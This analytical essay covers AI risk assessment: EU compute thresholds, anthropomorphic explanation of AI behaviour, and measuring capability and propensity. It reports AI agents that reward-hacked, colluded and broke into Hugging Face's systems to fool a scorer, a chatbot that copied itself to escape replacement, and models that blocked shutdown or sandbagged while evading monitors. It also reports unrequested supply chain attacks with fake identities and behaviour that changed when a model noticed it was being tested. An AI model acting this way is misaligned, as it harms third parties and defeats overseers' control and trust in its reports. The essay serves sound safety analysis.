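Lawmakers need a rule they can apply to a model before anyone has run tests like these. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

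Ren and colleagues estimated compute with a common rule, which multiplies the number of a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs slightly more than 10²⁵, so the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, although the two versions would be almost identical in ability. Any threshold creates cases like this, which are tolerable if the threshold only decides which models to examine more closely, but not if it is supposed to show which models are dangerous.

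The case for compute is mainly practical. A developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas testers can find dangerous abilities only afterwards, and only if they test well. The figure doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark or harness, and a model can't lower it by refusing to answer. In Ren and colleagues' study, compute predicted models' ranking on hazardous knowledge about as well as general capability scores did. And because very large training runs are expensive, a rule based on compute doesn't affect most small developers.

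The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised such rules in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a few years earlier because developers find better data and training methods. The same number of operations therefore produces a more capable model every year, and a model below the threshold today may be more capable than the models lawmakers had in mind when they set it.

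Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra worked for more than a day and could direct up to 64 copies of itself, and none of that computation would count towards the EU's threshold. The total also doesn't show what a developer used the compute for. Astra has one training compute figure but a different rating for each of three hazards. A law based only on how a model was trained can't account for an expert who might supply a missing step, or for whether anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

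Hooker's objections still allow regulators to use compute as a first filter, so long as they then test the models above the threshold and have some way of finding dangerous ones below it. The disagreement in Europe has mostly been about where to set the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and other experts supported revising it and also letting developers rebut the presumption that the law covers a model above it. With a higher threshold, the law would cover fewer models by default, but it still would not address dangerous models that need little compute. Letting developers rebut the presumption would at least give regulators evidence about what a particular model can do.

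The Commission can change the compute threshold without passing a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but gave less priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ operations in the following months, and the rules for general-purpose models were due to become enforceable in August.

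## What counts as anthropomorphism in explaining AI behaviour

People often explain what an AI system has done by saying what it wanted. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some commentators wrote about the agents' frustration and self-sacrifice. Others called this anthropomorphism, the mistake of crediting something with human qualities it lacks. The Associated Press later warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", as Columbia Journalism Review reported in *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026).

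The warning against anthropomorphism combines several claims that need different evidence. Saying that a system feels something is a claim about consciousness, for which there is no agreed test in machines, but saying that it "wants" to finish a task may only be a prediction about what it will do next.

### Four senses of the word

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to finish a report, and the agent disables a program that was about to shut it down. An observer could anthropomorphise the agent in at least four ways.

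| What the observer attributes | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings or consciousness | "The shutdown notice frightened it." | A good reason to think that the agent has no experiences |
| Motives that evolved in animals | "Like any living thing, it wants to survive." | The agent accepts shutdown whenever its task doesn't suffer |
| Goals and beliefs, as a way of predicting | "It wants to finish the report, so it will remove obstacles." | The agent usually leaves obstacles alone |
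| A human spread of abilities | "It got past the shutdown program, so it could fool its managers." | The agent fails at deceptions that a person with similar skills would manage |

In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, we assume that a thing has certain goals and beliefs and predict that it will do what is sensible given them. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the blogger Sean Goedecke gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move much better than "Stockfish is multiplying numbers", although both are true in a sense. The explanation works whether or not Stockfish has any experiences.

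Dennett also described a design stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from what its makers built it to do. We expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because someone built it to ring and set it for seven. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, Salvaggio (2026) recommends using both stances on AI. He says it can be useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but we should also ask where the "trying" came from.

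An argument against one kind of anthropomorphism may not apply to the others. Even if philosophers proved that no language model has experiences, we could still predict an agent's next move just as well by saying that it "wants to finish the report". An agent with no drive to survive might still resist shutdown in order to finish the report. It could also pursue the report relentlessly while being unable to do things that any office worker can, as current models' uneven test results would lead us to expect. But the kinds sometimes overlap. Human fear is partly a feeling, so anyone who says that an agent literally fears death attributes both an animal motive and an experience to it.

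The essayist Venkatesh Rao conflates several of these claims in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He thinks that special fears about AI come from imagining "super" versions of traits we see in ourselves, including sentience, intentionality and general intelligence. He argues that such fears make sense only if there is something it is like to be the system and its experience goes beyond ours in some way. He denies that current AI has any experience. He also points out that a printed bus timetable "thinks" a thousand moves ahead, which is a good objection to inferring a mind from one impressive number. But the agent that disables the shutdown program doesn't need experiences to do so. Rao would call it an ordinary engineering risk, like a bridge that might collapse. Whether engineers can handle it in the ordinary way depends on how well they can predict and contain the agent, which they can't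 infer from its lack of consciousness.

### Warnings from Yudkowsky and Drexler

Some people who fear an AI takeover have themselves warned against anthropomorphism, though critics often accuse such people of it. In a 2008 essay on AI as a global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky told readers not to expect human motives in a machine. He mentioned old science-fiction magazine covers that showed an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had assumed that a creature with an entirely different evolutionary history would find women attractive. Yudkowsky still thought that advanced AI could kill everyone without hating them, because it could have another use for their atoms.

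Yudkowsky therefore rejected animal motives as explanations of AI behaviour but kept goals. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks AI safety research hasn't questioned the comparison with animals enough. Evolution shaped animals as individuals, each with one viewpoint and one sequence of actions, that must survive in order to reproduce. Drexler says researchers assume, almost as a dogma, that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will be like this too. He even counts theorists' models of rational agents as anthropomorphic, since they began as idealised models of people.

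Drexler objects that researchers treat animal-like AI as inevitable rather than as one possibility, and so neglect other designs that might be safer. This is a strong objection to predictions about all possible AI. It is weaker once a developer has built an agent that works towards one goal for days, although his point about viewpoints still matters there. For example, if a thousand copies of a model work on a problem together, it isn't obvious whether we should look for the goals of each copy or of the whole group.

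### Hinton and the will to survive

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot that had learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He concluded, "They want to survive like we do."

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* went back to the experiment, which Apollo Research had run. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. They then showed it a company email saying that its replacement would not promote renewable energy. The email also made clear how the chatbot could copy itself to the new server.

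When the magazine asked Hinton about this, he said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4. He also argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it, so it will try to survive even if nobody tells it to.

Wanting to survive "like we do" is an animal motive, whereas survival as a subgoal follows from whatever task the agent has. If the email had said that the replacement would promote renewable energy even better, an agent that valued survival only for its task should have let the replacement go ahead, while one with an animal's drive to live should still have tried to escape. The experiment that Quanta describes fits both motives, so it doesn't support the comparison with us.

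The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also objected to the subgoal argument. She told the magazine that someone asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. This is a good reply to Hinton's use of "any", because people are intelligent agents and can pursue goals in moderation. But Apollo's instructions ruled out moderation, and the chatbot followed them. The result is still worrying, though more narrowly than Hinton suggested, because users may also give agents careless instructions.

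The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that a living cell cares about its surroundings because it must constantly rebuild itself or fall apart. On his account, a chatbot can't care about surviving because its existence doesn't similarly depend on what it writes, and anything that did care would put survival before any task. Quanta concluded that we have no reason to fear that AI will develop a will to live and deceive or destroy us to avoid shutdown, unless we tell it to.

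Di Paolo may be right about what caring is, but we can't infer from this whether a chatbot will resist shutdown. A program that copies itself to keep promoting renewable energy is as hard to switch off as one that fears death. The exception in Quanta's conclusion is also large, because people use agents to pursue goals. Mitchell herself added that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

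### The comparison with ape-language research

Researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers or users don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares the study of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The best-known ape was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs from Allen and Beatrix Gardner. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. But researchers chose the most impressive examples without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences"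 consisted of 16 signs begging repeatedly for an orange. The data fitted the simple explanation that Nim signed more or less at random until someone gave him what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, find similar faults in research on scheming. The first is that it relies on anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker asked if it was a robot. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

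Many studies also lack a suitable comparison. In one, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This shows that models follow instructions, not that they hide their abilities for reasons of their own. In another, researchers told models to complete a series of mathematics problems, then told them to shut down partway through, and the models sometimes blocked the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model that has to recommend dessert A may also waver between its two instructions if it learns that dessert B is better, but people wouldn't interpret this as a threat to humanity.

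They accept some of the results. In a study of cheating at chess, they agree that OpenAI's o3 cheated when it tried to rewrite the position on the board, which it did in 74% of games. But the same study counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, when they could have been bad moves.

Summerfield and colleagues' last complaint is about the language used to describe AI behaviour. A study of whether models know when they are being tested, for example, asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. A model could do this without knowing whether it was being tested itself, just as an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor. Someone who convincingly plays a gangster on stage might be gentle at home,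 and a model that blackmails a manager in an invented story might never do it elsewhere.

The demand for comparisons is sound and would improve the research whatever the results. The analogy with apes is weaker when the question is about danger. Terrace's explanation refuted the claim that Nim had learned language, because begging for oranges isn't language. But if an agent breaks into a hospital's computers because it followed a badly written instruction, the simple explanation is correct and the break-in has still happened. The actor analogy has the same limit. An actor's gun fires blanks, but, as Salvaggio points out, text that runs a program has acted on the world whether or not anyone intended it.

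Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously, and they list vague instructions to capable systems as one of its possible causes. The experiments of 2025 mostly couldn't show how models would behave without a researcher's story pushing them towards misconduct.

### What happened at Hugging Face

A year later, an incident occurred that no researcher had staged. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone on one task. By accident, perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed.

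METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and how some of them found that they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they didn't submit those answers. In the notes they wrote while working, they reasoned that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had used a forbidden method.

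Hundreds of agents therefore worked together on ways to fool the scorer. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to find out how the scorer worked, and about 700 eventually took part. As far as METR could tell, the scorer they were trying to fool didn't exist. OpenAI checked only the answers, so the agents could have passed days earlier.

### Civilisations, plots and motives

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold these events in a post called *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He wrote about the frustration the agents "felt", described the end of an agent's run as a form of death, and compared one coordinating agent to Philip II of Macedon. The columnist Parmy Olson criticised him in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, saying she saw no evidence that the agents had emotions or understood mortality. OpenAI instead attributed the events to reward hacking (getting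 a high score in a way the developers didn't intend), extreme persistence, and unauthorised communication. Olson remarked that a virus also does complicated and coordinated things in the body, but nobody credits it with loyalty, perhaps because it doesn't use words.

Patel replied to critics that he saw no value in refusing "the language of intention, motivation and collaboration" when it is hard to make sense of behaviour without it. This is a good defence of the intentional stance, but it doesn't justify talk of death or felt frustration. Olson makes the opposite mistake when she says that AI systems have no wants because they are code and not sentient. By that reasoning, we also couldn't say that Stockfish wants to protect its king. They could both be right about most of the incident, because her best arguments are about feelings and his are about prediction.

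Another explanation, from Archer and Suhendra's *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), is that language models are "plot extenders", which carry on whatever story their instructions have begun. They argue that people can step back when events show that a plan has become absurd but models can't, so the Hugging Face attack shows the limits of AI's generality. Much of the incident fits this explanation. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. But one agent called it malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access because that would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Archer and Suhendra could answer that a character with scruples is also part of a familiar plot. But their theory would then fit an agent that joined and an agent that refused equally well, which would weaken it as an explanation.

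Salvaggio criticises what he calls radical intentionalism, the view that a model's intentions are the only explanation worth pursuing. He focuses instead on OpenAI's choices. The company gave agents impossible tasks, let many of them run for days, and connected them through shared software that let them find each other. These facts explain why the trouble began where it did, but not why the agents targeted Hugging Face in particular. To explain that, we need to know what they expected to find there.

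METR, which was trying to establish the facts, used the language of motives throughout. It reported that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and described agents as altruistic towards their "peers". It also counted the reasons, sometimes several per agent, in the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 mentioned getting at the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping others.

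These counts may be inaccurate, because a language model did the classification and METR had no time to check it carefully. METR also found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. Even accurate counts would be better evidence of what the agents wrote than of why they acted, because an agent's notes may not reveal what caused its behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave models a hint to the right answer. The models often used the hint, but they mentioned it in only 20–30% of those cases.

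The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more restrained reading, according to The Indian Express. They said that the agents were still trying to complete their assigned tasks, and that there is little evidence so far that the agents have persistent goals of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor also explain the behaviour in terms of goals, but they trace those goals to the assigned tasks.

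### What each description would have predicted

We can compare these descriptions by asking what someone who held them would have expected to happen.

The agents' belief about the scorer is the clearest success for the intentional stance. If we say only that training had made the agents do whatever earned a pass, we would expect them to submit their correct answers on the first day. If we add that they believed a scorer would read their records, we can predict that they would hold the answers back and look for ways to alter those records, which they did. The belief was false, so no description of the actual test could have predicted this behaviour. An engineer might prefer to say that the model "represented" a scorer, but that word would serve the same purpose in the explanation as "believed".

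A fear of death would have made the agents reluctant to end their own runs. Some of the group's experiments risked ending the run of the agent that tried them, yet coordinators found volunteers, especially among agents that had little time left or no longer expected to pass. One agent with a lot of time left hesitated, but its notes were about losing its chance at the task. It went ahead because its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". Patel quoted another agent that had written about its gut feeling before a sacrifice. Whatever that phrase reflects, we can predict which agents volunteered from their chances of passing, without mentioning feelings or a will to live.

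METR found that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with their records, but the reasoning it saw was always about deceiving the automated scorer. Attempts to avoid detection by people seemed rare and weak, although METR warned that its analysis could have missed some. Calling the affair a conspiracy can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the agents were hiding from their human overseers. The agents also discussed cheating quite openly in their own notes, which human conspirators would probably have disguised first. METR suggests that this may be a result of training, since OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write there. The design stance explains this openness better than a comparison with people does.

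"Civilisation" fit the group slightly better than "conspiracy". The agents divided up the work, gave certain agents charge of shared resources, and let others veto risky plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, the agents began to sign their messages. But human groups usually contain free-riders, who benefit from other people's work without contributing, and METR noticed none among the agents. The agents also understood very short messages that seemed to lack any context. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single model, and METR thinks this may be why they understood each other so easily. No human society consists of near-identical copies, so calling the group a civilisation leaves out perhaps the most useful fact about it.

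These agents could organise hundreds of others and still make mistakes that a competent office manager would avoid. One announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, then allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Others noticed that their environments had restarted a few times, confidently predicted the next restart, and were wrong. A reader who pictures such an agent as Philip of Macedon would expect better judgement.

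### The case for humanlike description

Goedecke thinks the incident supports anthropomorphism. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to have a personality, so we should expect them to behave like people in many ways. He says that thinking of the agents as humanlike can explain several things they did, including helping others at no benefit to themselves, forming a hierarchy, and arguing, whereas someone who thinks of them as mere programs needs a new theory for each. He doesn't claim that the agents are conscious. We can reasonably say that Hamlet wants justice, even though Hamlet isn't conscious.

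Some of Goedecke's critics would accept his premise about training. Summerfield and colleagues, who are wary of humanlike language, note that the training text is full of human schemes to deceive people and gain power, and think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise them. The dispute on this point is partly about words, because Goedecke says that anyone who expects a text predictor to act like the people who wrote the text already agrees with him.

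Goedecke's list is less convincing as evidence. The best alternative explanation is the agents' training, which could also account for several behaviours at once. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations. Such training could have produced the helpfulness and the hierarchy, but METR didn't investigate it. Researchers could test the two explanations by putting a model without this training in the same position. If it also helped other agents to its own disadvantage, the habit probably came from human text. If it ignored them, the best examples on Goedecke's list would no longer support his explanation.

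"Humanlike" is also too vague to predict much by itself. People cooperate, free-ride, obey and rebel, so an observer who expected humanlike agents could have explained a mutiny as easily as the teamwork that occurred. The comparison becomes useful when we use it to make a specific prediction, such as that an agent under pressure will make the same excuses a person would, and then check it. Models' test results are uneven, which is a good reason not to infer one humanlike quality from another.

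*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* argues that thinking of AI as humanlike may give the public a more accurate sense of the risk than thinking of it as a tool, because people pursue goals, deceive each other and can be dangerous in proportion to their abilities. But it also argues that AI systems lack the innate social instincts that restrain most people. If so, it would be a serious mistake to assume that a polite agent is as safe as a polite person.

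The Hugging Face agents are an awkward case for this argument. They were generous to one another, yet METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Their silence could mean either that they lacked the human instinct to care about people outside the group or that they had copied a human failing, since employees who discover wrongdoing also often stay loyal to their colleagues and keep quiet.

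## What capability-based assessment measures and leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark have both argued that the danger of advanced AI lies in competence rather than malice. A chess program beats people without disliking them, and a system that ran a city's water supply very effectively for the wrong purpose could deprive people of water without wishing them harm. An assessor who accepts this argument can test a system's abilities and ignore its feelings.

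But competence isn't dangerous by itself. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) cites Russell for the concern that AI will pursue, with superhuman competence, a goal its creators didn't intend. An equally competent system that did only what decent people intended would not be a concern. So Russell and Tegmark give a reason to ignore whether a system hates us, but not to ignore what it tends to do. An assessor can safely ignore a system's tendencies only when it is unable to do the harm at all.

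### Inability arguments

In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Such an argument forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Applied to a hospital, the reasoning might go like this:

1. To shut down the hospital's computers, the system would have to break into a defended network.
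2. Testers tried hard to get the system to break into such networks, and it failed.
3. The tests were no harder than the real task, and an attacker could not get better work out of the system than the testers did.
4. So the system cannot shut down the hospital's computers.

If the premises are true, the conclusion holds regardless of the system's goals or who is using it. The first premise fails if there is another way in, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. The third is usually the hardest to establish. It depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. A model might fail because it had poor tools or the testers stopped it too soon. AISI found in 2026 that letting agents use more computing power changed both their measured capability and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

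Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test, shows how much a test result can depend on the time limit. It simulates the network of a fictional research company, without the planted weaknesses of AISI's earlier simulations. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, at least six of the 11 would have counted as failures.

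Chance also affects assessment results. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts will fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. An attacker who made 20 attempts with the same model would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

A test result is therefore only a lower bound on capability, since a model that fails a task might succeed with more time or help. But the bound applies to the task as tested, which may be easier than the real one. Zero Energy had no security staff, AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections, and a mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems from the start. We therefore can't conclude that either Astra model would get past a competent security team. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made the same point, though it still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

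Inferring inability from failure also assumes that the system tried, which is an assumption about how it tends to behave in tests. A model that sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did badly on a test, would look incapable. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without the monitors catching it. In a passage quoted by the news outlet Transformer, the company wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". These tests don't show that Astra sandbags when nobody has asked it to.

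### When the system can do it

Once a system has done a dangerous task under realistic conditions, the only remaining reasons to think it safe are that something will stop it or that it will rarely attempt the task. OpenAI was in this position with cyberattacks when it rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level.

Access to tools and targets can matter as much as skill. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking test with internet access turned on and the filters that normally block attacks turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, some directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of being alerted. In a closed simulation, the same actions would not have reached any real people or organisations.

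People can also change an AI system's access without changing the model. A company can give an agent a copy of its customer database instead of the original, or let it draft emails but not send them. An assessment of the model alone can't account for such decisions.

### Measuring propensity by counting

Testers can measure a propensity by counting what a system does, without settling whether it wants anything. AISI, for example, counts a model as cheating when it takes a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve a task's goal. In AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

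AISI later tested whether models would carry out a supply chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people use, when nobody had requested one. The targets were simulated and outside the scope of the task, and AISI had switched off the filters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

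Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. The requests didn't prevent the attacks, though we might count them in Astra's favour if we judged it as we would an employee.

The 29.2% reflects skill as well as propensity, because a model has to be able to complete an attack as well as start one. If Astra and Sol had both attempted attacks in 30% of runs and succeeded in 97% and 21% of those attempts, respectively, they would have completed attacks at almost exactly the rates AISI found. But AISI also reports that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. To separate skill from propensity, we would need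 to count attempts as well as completed attacks.

Instructions also make a large difference. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in an earlier AISI test, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions left it unclear whether the internet was in scope, but in only two of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited internet access. Even the lower rate would mean about 40 attacks in 10,000 runs. Because the rate depends so much on the instructions, testers need to state the conditions under which they measured a propensity, just as they need to for a capability.

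OpenAI has made at least one release decision because of propensity. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead about two months later. Capability alone doesn't explain the decision, because OpenAI had already released one model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it described GPT-6.2 Astra as one of its two most capable models for cybersecurity.

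### How a weaker model can pose more risk

We can combine these quantities in a simple formula:

expected successful attacks = runs × access × propensity × capability

Access is the share of runs in which the model can reach a target. Propensity is the chance that it attacks if it can reach one, and capability is the chance that the attack succeeds. Two hypothetical models, F and G, can reach a target in every run.

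| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.5% | 10% |
| Capability | 80% | 20% |
| Expected successful attacks in 1,000 runs | 4 | 20 |

F's attacks are four times as likely to succeed as G's, but G causes five times as many successful attacks because it tries 20 times as often. If the company using G let it reach outside computers in only one run out of ten, G's successful attacks would fall from 20 to 2, compared with F's 4.

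The comparison also changes if a criminal gets around both models' safeguards and makes them attempt an attack in every run. F would then succeed 800 times and G 200. Capability matters most when a person misuses a model, because that person supplies the intention. When the model acts without anyone asking, its own propensity matters too. A company worried about accidents might therefore reasonably choose F, even though F should concern the police more than G does.

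The formula counts attacks but doesn't measure how much harm each one does. If each of F's attacks did ten times as much harm as one of G's, F would cause twice as much total harm as G in the table's example. The formula also treats runs as separate, which would be a mistake if agents could recruit each other, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

### Whether propensity carries over from one test to another

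One good exam result can be a poor guide to what else a model can do. Similarly, if a model stays within its limits on one test, it can be hard to predict whether it will do so elsewhere.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test from very hard hacking puzzles, in which the player proves success by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in the system that ran the test, where the model was not supposed to look. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on these locations in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. The table compares this result with others from OpenAI and with AISI's simulations.

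| Test | What the rate measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: planted flag | Attacked the planted locations | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: blocked command | Tried to get around the block | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: workplace warnings | Looked for a way around the warning | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: office and browser tasks | Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
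| AISI: simulated software projects | Completed an unrequested supply chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Sol oversteps more often than Astra on all four OpenAI tests, but less often on AISI's. Sol's rate ranges from 5% to 64%, so no single number describes it. The rate also depends on the test settings. OpenAI's launch announcement gives Sol's rate as 48% rather than 55.4% for what seems to be the same planted-flag test.

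The reversal has several possible explanations. AISI's test requires more skill, which would favour Astra. OpenAI also penalises cheating during training, and what the model learned may have carried over to tests that resemble that training but not to AISI's simulations. OpenAI says it built the planted-flag test to see whether the lesson would carry over to an unfamiliar situation, and Astra's zero is some evidence that it did. But the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard puzzles, and OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

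Researchers could study overstepping as they study ability, by giving many models many tests of it and checking whether the rates correlate. Two models are far too few, because any two tests would then appear to correlate perfectly, either positively or negatively. Even a strong correlation would not solve the problem of finding new kinds of misbehaviour. AISI based its simulations partly on past incidents and considers that approach useful, but it describes finding failures that no earlier model has shown as an urgent and open question.

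### Whether propensity changes with capability

A more capable model might be better at understanding what people want, or better at pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues looked at a related question, whether models fail in a consistent direction or at random. If a model answers the same question 30 times and always picks the same wrong answer, its error is bias. If it picks different answers each time, much of its error is variance. They use the formula

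error = bias² + variance

and define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have high bias and low incoherence.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors became. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, with similar accuracy in both groups, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain the effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

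Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, repeated checking should help. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in their experiment, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues also accept that bias could outweigh variance if developers trained models towards badly chosen goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were close to this exception, because they were pursuing high scores in ways that OpenAI didn't intend.

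Their measure can also make well-organised misconduct look random, because it compares runs with each other, not the steps within a run. If each of Astra's simulated runs is scored 1 for completing a supply chain attack and 0 otherwise, with 0 as the right result, the average error is 0.292. The squared bias is 0.292², or about 0.085, and the variance is the remaining 0.207, so 71% of the error counts as incoherent. If Astra had attacked in only 1% of runs, the figure would be 99%, even though Astra would have taken many steps towards one result in each of those attacks.

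So the study provides little evidence about how often more capable models will overstep. The comparison between Sol and Astra is also inconclusive, since the more capable model did better on OpenAI's tests and worse on AISI's.

### When models notice that they are being tested

All these frequencies come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. AISI calls this the main limitation of its supply chain results. According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo Research found signs that Astra had detected the test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

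Suppose a model oversteps in 3% of test runs, but never when it notices it is being tested. If it notices in 40% of runs, it oversteps in 5% of the runs where it doesn't notice. If it notices in 95% of runs, it oversteps in 60% of the remaining runs. The same test result could therefore come from a fairly safe model or a very dangerous one. Testers can't easily tell which, because they can see that the model has noticed only when this shows in what it writes.

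AISI's 29.2% could also be too high, because a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack more freely than it would in real life. AISI says only that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

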